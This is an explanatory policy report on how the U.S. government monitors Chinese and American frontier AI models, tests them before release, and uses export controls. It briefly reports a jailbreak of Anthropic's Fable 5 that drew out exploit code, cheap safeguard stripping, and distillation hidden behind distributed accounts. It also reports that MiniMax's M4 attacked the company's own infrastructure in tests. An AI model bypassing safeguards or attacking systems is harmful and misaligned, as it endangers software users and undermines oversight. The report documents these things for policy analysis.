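# What the U.S. government can see of foreign AI development, and how far it can work with foreign developers

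## What a government can know about an AI model at each stage of its life

The United States government follows the development of artificial intelligence abroad, above all in China, with far less help from developers than it gets at home. Its main concern is frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Five American developers of such models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have signed voluntary agreements that let government testers examine a model before its public release and, as CIO Dive reported, keep examining it afterwards. No Chinese developer has signed one, so the government relies on the published models themselves, intelligence, the customer logs of American companies, satellite images, and records of who bought which chips. How much the government can learn from each source depends on the stage of the model's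 life, from the purchase of chips to the time when other people build products on the finished model.

### Weights, compute and the main Chinese developers

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text or solves problems well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, for example by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

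Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which is often measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 such chips. A project of that size needs a building, a power supply and many purchase orders, all of which outsiders can look for.

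Developers offer a finished model in two main ways. With an API, customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer keeps the weights, sees the requests and can cut a customer off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Most top American models are available only by subscription or API, while many Chinese firms publish their weights along with detailed technical reports, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee.

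Four Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. It plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's figures; Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. DeepSeek makes models under its own name, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM series and is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face restrictions on receiving U.S. technology. In July 2026 The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* described Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as the latest models, both about to become free to download.

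### Why Washington wants to know, and which agencies look

The most obvious reason for a government to monitor AI development is to get early warning of danger. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that without monitoring, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper recommends tracking progress abroad as well as at home, so that a government notices when a rival nears a dangerous threshold.

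A few weeks' warning about a dangerous model at least gives defenders, such as banks and utilities, time to patch their software before attackers can use the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, the developer of Mythos Preview, an American model, had thought it too dangerous for general release. The committee says a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from a model like Zhipu's.

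Export policy depends on the same knowledge. Chan argues that U.S. limits on chip exports have slowed Chinese labs in the near term, yet the labs remain close behind, probably through some mix of efficient design, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Customs enforcement might reduce smuggling but would do nothing about efficient design, so officials need to know how much each method contributes. They also need some idea of what China can build before they negotiate over it, and the two governments have been moving towards talks on AI safety since the Beijing summit of May 2026.

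The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told several agencies to monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the instruction because DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers a few months earlier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, does the technical testing. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and possible backdoors in them. CAISI cannot license a model or hold up its release. The title of the NIST document is the centre's new name, which reflects the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super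 intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), though NIST's headlines still use the older acronym.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and has its own specialists in cyber attack and defence. In September 2026 it joined the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, in a public warning about Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

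Little of what the wider intelligence agencies find becomes public, but on 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that a new CIA unit briefs leading American AI companies on where China's AI work is advancing or struggling. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, and TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) both repeat the Post's caveat that it could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The briefings suggest that the CIA believes it knows something worth sharing, but outsiders can't judge how good that knowledge is. Any account based on public sources probably understates what the U.S. government can see.

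The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also within Commerce, runs export controls and so handles licence applications for advanced chips. The group also includes the Treasury. Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI, but Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade negotiations that gave rise to the AI talks. A small staff there has to coordinate with everyone else.

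### One model, from chips to customers

A company building a new frontier model starts by buying chips, and a government would like to know how many, what kind, and where they end up. The buyer knows all of this. The manufacturer and its dealers know what they sold, and BIS knows what it licensed. For a Chinese buyer, those American records give only a minimum, because they leave out smuggled chips, chips the company rents in third countries, and Chinese chips. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's market in 2025, according to industry figures Chan cites; before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90% or more. To help BIS counter smuggling, the Action Plan called for closer work with the intelligence agencies and for exploring location verification, a way to check where a chip is.

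The chips go into a data centre. The largest American sites are reaching a gigawatt of power, and a building near that size, with its cooling plant and substations, is hard to hide from a satellite. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images, but they can't tell from the images which chips are inside, or whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

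The next stage is the main training run, or pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months. A government would want to know when the run starts, how much compute it uses, what data goes in and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. The paper calls the burden light, since only a few companies could attempt such runs in 2025, and only once or twice a year. Reports on foreign cloud jobs could cover Chinese labs that rent computers from an American provider, because the provider has a record of the job and Washington can question it. There is no such record if the lab trains on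 its own machines in China. Developers usually publish a technical report after the run. China's frontier labs have, with some exceptions, published openly about their models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), but such reports are the developer's own account and arrive when the work is over.

Later training, or post-training, makes the raw model useful. Developers show it worked examples, reward good answers, and teach it what to refuse. This stage typically needs less compute than pre-training, so chip counts and satellite images reveal little about it, yet it can change what a model can do. Distillation also usually happens at this stage. When a Chinese developer distills an American model, the requests pass through the American company's API, so that company holds part of the evidence about the Chinese model. That evidence is incomplete.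 Chan describes campaigns that used distributed networks of accounts to hide their origin, and logs of what someone extracted do not show how much it helped. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to genuine innovations in Chinese labs' published research. Resolving this disagreement would require training records that only the Chinese developers have.

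Before release, a developer normally tests the model, including for dangerous skills such as finding software flaws or helping with a biological weapon. An American developer can share the results and let CAISI run its own tests. In China, the state receives some of this information. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires security assessments from developers of foundational language models, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis. Beijing may still know less about dangerous capabilities than this requirement suggests, because the regulator mainly handles online content, algorithms and data, and no Chinese agency has both expertise in frontier risks and authority over them.

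A company may also use a finished model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders learn less at this stage because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, internal use doesn't produce the user reports, outside research and press coverage that follow a public release whether or not the company wants them. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may give a model access to their own code or let it launch training runs, so that an unreleased model helps build a later public one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Two state laws of 2025,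 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, provide for quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. But Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries need not include the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent check.

For Chinese companies there is not even a summary, so outside observers speculate. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told the news site Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it is "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec made a similar point in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Neither identifies such a model. Knowledge from the first stage helps a little, because a lab cannot have used more compute than it could buy or rent. But efficient methods and distillation let a lab do more with the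 same compute, so this limit only loosely indicates how capable a private model could be.

If the Chinese developer releases the model's weights, CAISI can download them and test the model on its own computers, as often as it likes and without the developer watching. In that respect, an outsider can study a Chinese open-weight model more closely than an American model available only through an API. But the weights do not include the training data, and CAISI cannot tell from them whether the company kept a stronger version for itself.

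After a model is released through an API, its developer can see who uses it and what they ask for. An American developer can report misuse, but for a Chinese API, the Chinese company holds those logs. If the weights are open, nobody has a complete record of the model's use. Download sites count downloads, but users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Such undisclosed use is the House committees' chief worry about Chinese models in American firms.

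The table compares what an American developer can share, which is more than the law requires, with the evidence the U.S. government has about a Chinese developer.

| Stage | A U.S. developer can hand over | For a Chinese developer, Washington relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Orders and inventory | Sales and licence records, smuggling cases |
| Data centre | Site, power use, number of chips | Satellite images |
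| Main training run | Start date, compute, data | Estimates from hardware; a technical report afterwards |
| Later training | Methods, data sources, safeguards | The same report; American API logs that suggest distillation |
| Internal tests | Results, and access for government testers | Results the developer chooses to publish |
| Internal use | Tasks, permissions, incidents | Intelligence, if there is any |
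| Release | Access before the public | The weights or the API, on the day everyone gets them |
| Use by others | API logs and misuse reports | Download counts, surveys of users, traces in attacks |

### Visibility and cooperation

Visibility means that a government knows something about a model, by whatever route. Cooperation means that the developer gives the government information, answers follow-up questions, and will at least listen to requests for changes. A government can have a lot of one and hardly any of the other. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed the model. CAISI had no agreement through which it could ask Zhipu to delay the release or fix the model first, and a later fix would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. American developers do cooperate, but much about them remains hidden because information about their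 internal systems usually becomes available only when they choose to release it.

Efforts to learn more about foreign AI development can also make it harder to work with foreign developers. The day after the report on the CIA briefings, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing was "gravely concerned" and accused U.S. intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets. The Asia Society analysts write that Washington can be suspicious too, and can easily hear a demand for sensitive American technology when Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system under test.

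The U.S. government still cannot learn some facts without cooperation. Chan gives the example of an attacker who splits a job across American and Chinese API providers so that no single company sees enough to recognise it, and suggests a channel for the two countries to share suspicious patterns of use. The U.S. government can ask American providers for their logs, but the companies running the servers in China would have to agree to search theirs.

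## The testing agreements between Washington and U.S. developers

American developers give the government access to their models under agreements that each company has signed with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the main terms.

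### What the developers hand over

CAISI gets models before the public does, and developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version refuses dangerous requests, such as attacking a piece of software, so testing it may not reveal whether the model could carry them out. The modified version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

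The government can also test a model's safeguards. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the U.S. government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

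The agreements allow for testing in classified environments, which should let evaluators use secret material without showing it to the company. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. Testing can continue after release, when the developer is still adjusting the safeguards and many users are looking for ways around them.

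By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the tests came before a release, how long they took or how they were spread across the companies, so the number is hard to interpret. No Chinese developer has offered U.S. officials access to its unreleased models. The companies can use the findings to improve their products. The government learns how capable the best American models are, which also gives CAISI a baseline for the Chinese models it tests after release.

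### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The CAISI agreements cover national security risks in general. In June 2026 President Trump added a second arrangement that deals only with cyber capabilities and gives the leading role to the NSA.

The order was a change of direction for Trump, who in January 2025 had revoked a Biden order requiring AI companies to run safety tests and share the results (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). By the spring of 2026 some officials were talking about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then called it off after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The draft had given the government access to a model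 for up to 90 days, which the version Trump signed on 2 June cut to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model passes the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The order doesn't say how long the partner stage lasts, so the public may wait more than 30 days for the model.

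Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, because the criteria are secret. Some secrecy may be justified, since a developer who has seen a test can train a model to do well or badly on it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, though an extra assessor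 would add time and cost.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. An official said on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, 高 writes, so the official may have called the framework final too soon. The White House showed the details only to the companies it had invited. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework.

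*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework as saying that it would not apply to open-weight models. One possible reason is that open models still trailed the top American ones. But since nobody can recall published weights, a month's warning would arguably be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The reported framework would also not cover a Chinese company's open models, even if the company wanted to take part.

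The secrecy has domestic critics too. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it uses to assess models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

Since then the administration has relied on further promises from the companies. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Microsoft, one of the five companies with announced CAISI testing agreements, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia did,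 though neither has an announced testing agreement. In December the White House said that companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). An auditor could learn things about a company that a month of model testing would not reveal, but how much of that reaches the government will depend on the standards.

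### How voluntary the cooperation is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used other means to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

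Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the directive did not cover. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as not new. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which makes the government's side difficult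 to assess.

Commerce issued the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell a particular company that the company needs an export licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce cited both its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

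The directive's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had told industry in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, but the new letter treated API access as an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

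Anthropic and the government settled their dispute in less than three weeks. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards.

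Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks (methods of getting past safeguards) promptly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was already happening, but after the episode the government had at least a promise of more access than before.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a model's release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies. It had expected that it might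 need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration believed the delay would help intelligence agencies find threats before hostile users got the model.

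Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", and said it was accepting the limits because it saw them as the strongest path to a broad release. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

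Officials have described their role differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, after a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The official's account fits the June order, which creates no power to approve models. But the order leaves export control law intact, and OpenAI received its request within two weeks of a rival's newest product becoming unavailable overnight. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the result is a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

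The government helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the launch, but still suspended the model three days after it. Cooperating therefore doesn't make a company's release date more certain, which weakens one of the reasons to cooperate. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the administration for "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

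### Why American companies take part

The June order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a company could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming a trusted partner. Trusted-partner status matters both to firms that sell their own models and to firms that want early use of someone else's. Procurement is useful because the government can favour cooperative suppliers without requiring cooperation, but it has little influence on developers that do not sell to federal agencies.

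Reputation also gives companies a reason to take part, though it works more slowly. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with many participants will tend to become the standard for judging a company's care, and that companies outside it may face informal pressure. If four leading developers let the government test for dangerous capabilities, the fifth will have to explain to customers and investors why it does not. Taking part also gives a company some say in the rules. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 while working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases, and only the companies at the August meeting saw the framework.

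Washington's strongest source of leverage over U.S. developers is its legal jurisdiction over them. The Commerce Department could direct Anthropic by letter because the company is American and faces legal consequences at home if it disobeys. Anthropic also employs foreign nationals and serves customers abroad, so a rule that covered only foreigners was enough to halt the whole product. Commerce did not need to prove in advance that Fable 5 was dangerous, and Anthropic complied the same day while disputing the reasons. Even if a court eventually rejects the department's reading of the law, a developer with a new model to sell can rarely wait for the judgment.

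### What the government still does not see at home

The developer decides when to bring a model to the government. Under the June order, the company asks whether its model meets the threshold, and NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements mentions no duty to report a training run, its data or its compute. Testing can show that a model is good at finding software flaws, but not how the developer gave it that ability or how soon a better model will follow.

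A larger gap is developers' internal use of their models. The 30 days of access come just before release to partners, so access may begin months after the developer started using the model internally, and it never begins if the developer does not release the model. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so the agreements can cover internal use when a developer allows it, but outsiders cannot know how many other unreleased models CAISI has not seen.

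Coverage is also uneven. The NSA's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it. CAISI can examine such a model under its own agreements if the developer has signed one. The reported exemption for American open-weight models means officials must either rely on those agreements or wait until the developer publishes the weights.

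Much of the other evidence about safety still comes from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests developers run themselves or on assessors they choose. CAISI's work is a partial exception, but government testers have limited time with each model. In the Fable 5 case, the government took part in testing the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers later found the bypass that alarmed the administration.

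The information is also spread across several offices. CAISI holds the testing agreements, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In August, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were leading the work jointly, and the White House had not put any one of them in charge.

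## Why no Chinese developer has such an agreement

Suppose Moonshot sends CAISI its next Kimi model a month before publishing the weights. The transfer itself would be easy. Moonshot would lose only a month of secrecy, and CAISI could run the model on its own computers, as it does with Chinese models it downloads after release. Zhipu could do the same with its next GLM model. For either exchange to happen, U.S. export officials would have to tolerate it, CAISI would have to want it, Beijing would have to allow it, and the company would need a reason to do it.

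### Export rules and the Entity List

Zhipu looks like the harder case. In January 2025, an interagency committee decided to add the company and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, for the stated reason that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone sending them an item covered by U.S. export regulations now needs a licence, and applications face a "presumption of denial".

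Those rules restrict what others send to Zhipu, not what Zhipu sends to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Can I purchase items from a company* explains that the bureau has authority only over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that an American company may deal with a listed one, though the bureau treats any such transaction as a red flag. One worry, the bureau notes elsewhere, is that a listed company may be reselling American goods it obtained without authorisation. A model that Zhipu trained itself is hardly a resold American good, so the listing does not stop CAISI from accepting a copy.

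CAISI might be exporting controlled technology to a listed company if it lent Zhipu its testing software or gave it the private feedback that American developers get, such as how CAISI had broken a safeguard. Inviting Zhipu's engineers to Washington would not solve the problem, because showing controlled technology or source code to a listed company's employee inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Published information falls outside the regulations, so Zhipu can read CAISI's public reports. It therefore looks lawful for Zhipu to hand over a model and for CAISI to test it without giving private feedback, but Zhipu would gain very little from that arrangement.

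Zhipu can ask to be removed from the list by applying in English with supporting evidence. Once Commerce has checked the request, the committee, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, has 30 days to review it. The committee adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department could block the request. The U.S. government could also license a narrow exchange about safety while Zhipu stays on the list. The law allows either step, and taking either would be a political decision.

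Moonshot is not on the list, so U.S. export law is a minor obstacle to working with it. CAISI could discuss most findings with Moonshot, though some advanced technology needs a licence for export to anyone in China.

### Secret tests and Washington politics

Testing a Chinese model could also expose U.S. government secrets. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis explains that publishing the thresholds in the NSA's classified benchmark could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. How much a test would reveal depends on where the model runs. If CAISI tested an unreleased Kimi model through Moonshot's API, every question would go to Moonshot's servers, where the company could store it and train on it. If CAISI had the weights, it could run the model on an isolated computer without sending the questions to Moonshot.

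Test results could still reveal a secret threshold. If CAISI told Moonshot whether each version of a model had crossed it, the company could submit a series of slightly different versions and work out roughly where the threshold lay. CAISI could prevent this by withholding classified results or using only unclassified tests. Secrecy therefore limits what CAISI could tell a Chinese developer, but it does not prevent CAISI from accepting a model for testing.

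No Chinese company could expect the closest kind of cooperation, such as Anthropic's partnership with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, and the two have developed safeguards together.

Politics is probably the larger obstacle on the American side. According to the Asia Society analysts, the White House pushed out CAISI's head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. A director who signed an agreement with a company in Beijing could face stronger opposition. In Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A Chinese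 developer could advertise a CAISI agreement as American approval, which neither committee would want.

CAISI also has less reason to ask if the developer publishes the weights, because it gets the same file a month later without negotiating or owing anything in return. The extra month would matter most for a model with dangerous cyber skills. But according to the Asia Society analysis, U.S. officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously even with China's AI safety researchers. A request to a Chinese company would therefore be a big step.

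### Whether U.S. law can compel a foreign developer

The Commerce Department lacks the leverage over Moonshot that it had over Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute. It can forbid Americans to sell chips to Moonshot, but it has no practical way to make a developer in Beijing hand over an unpublished file.

A Chinese company that sells API access to customers in San Francisco or New York could plausibly fall under both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and does not require the developer to be American. Its heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State.

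Applying either law to a Chinese developer would be difficult. A regulator would first have to show that the model crossed the compute threshold, and the records are in China. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but it is less clear whether start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu do. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it might struggle to collect them from a company with no U.S. assets. A developer that complied fully would publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither law requires it to give CAISI a model before release.

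Access to the American market offers more leverage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, proposes that Commerce use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. These restrictions would be based on tests done after a model's release. But Commerce could let American cloud companies host a Chinese model only if CAISI had received it a month before the public.

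Moonshot might have a reason to accept the condition. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, so it evidently hopes to earn money from large hosts. But the condition would not affect a developer that did not care about American revenue, and it would not stop anyone from downloading the weights. It would also make it easy for Beijing to call safety testing a trade barrier.

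### What Beijing could forbid

Three areas of Chinese law could affect a transfer to CAISI. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and related rules require a security review before "important data" leaves the country. CAISI is not a law-enforcement body, but it is part of the department that enforces U.S. export controls, so a careful lawyer at Moonshot would want to ask Chinese authorities before transferring anything.

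China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. An ordinary commercial model should not contain any, but a developer that also works for the army or the security ministries might have training data or special versions that do. The U.S. government said it listed Zhipu because of the company's military role.

China also keeps a catalogue of techniques that cannot be exported without a licence. In 2020, during the dispute over selling TikTok, it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation.

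Moonshot and Zhipu have nevertheless published weights that anyone in the world can download, and Beijing has let them, so it would be hard to argue that sending weights abroad is illegal in itself. But all three sets of rules give officials wide discretion, so in practice Beijing would decide on political grounds whether to bar a private, early transfer to the U.S. government. It could easily treat such a transfer differently from a public release.

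Moonshot also could not be sure whose permission it needed. China's commerce ministry runs the export controls, but the Asia Society analysts write that higher-ranking bodies, such as the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, can intervene when strategic technology is involved. They see signs of the commission's growing influence in recent cases of AI firms restructuring overseas.

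Beijing may also become stricter. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation could change soon because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the frontier.

At least one Chinese developer, Shanghai-based MiniMax, has already restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new model, M4, and will provide them only to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke some modern cryptographic schemes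 and attacked the company's infrastructure. CAISI would very much want to test these capabilities, but the downloadable version may not show them.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a more extreme scenario, in which China's most powerful model stays inside laboratories and government ministries and everyone else hears only rumours. If Chinese developers move in that direction, early access will become more valuable to Washington. It will also become much harder to get, because Moonshot could no longer tell Beijing that CAISI was only receiving what the public would have in a month.

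### The cost of appearing to answer to Washington

As soon as Commerce announced the listing, Zhipu said the decision lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, which already had all the core technology it needed (Yicai Global, *Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). By contrast, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt business confidence and international cooperation.

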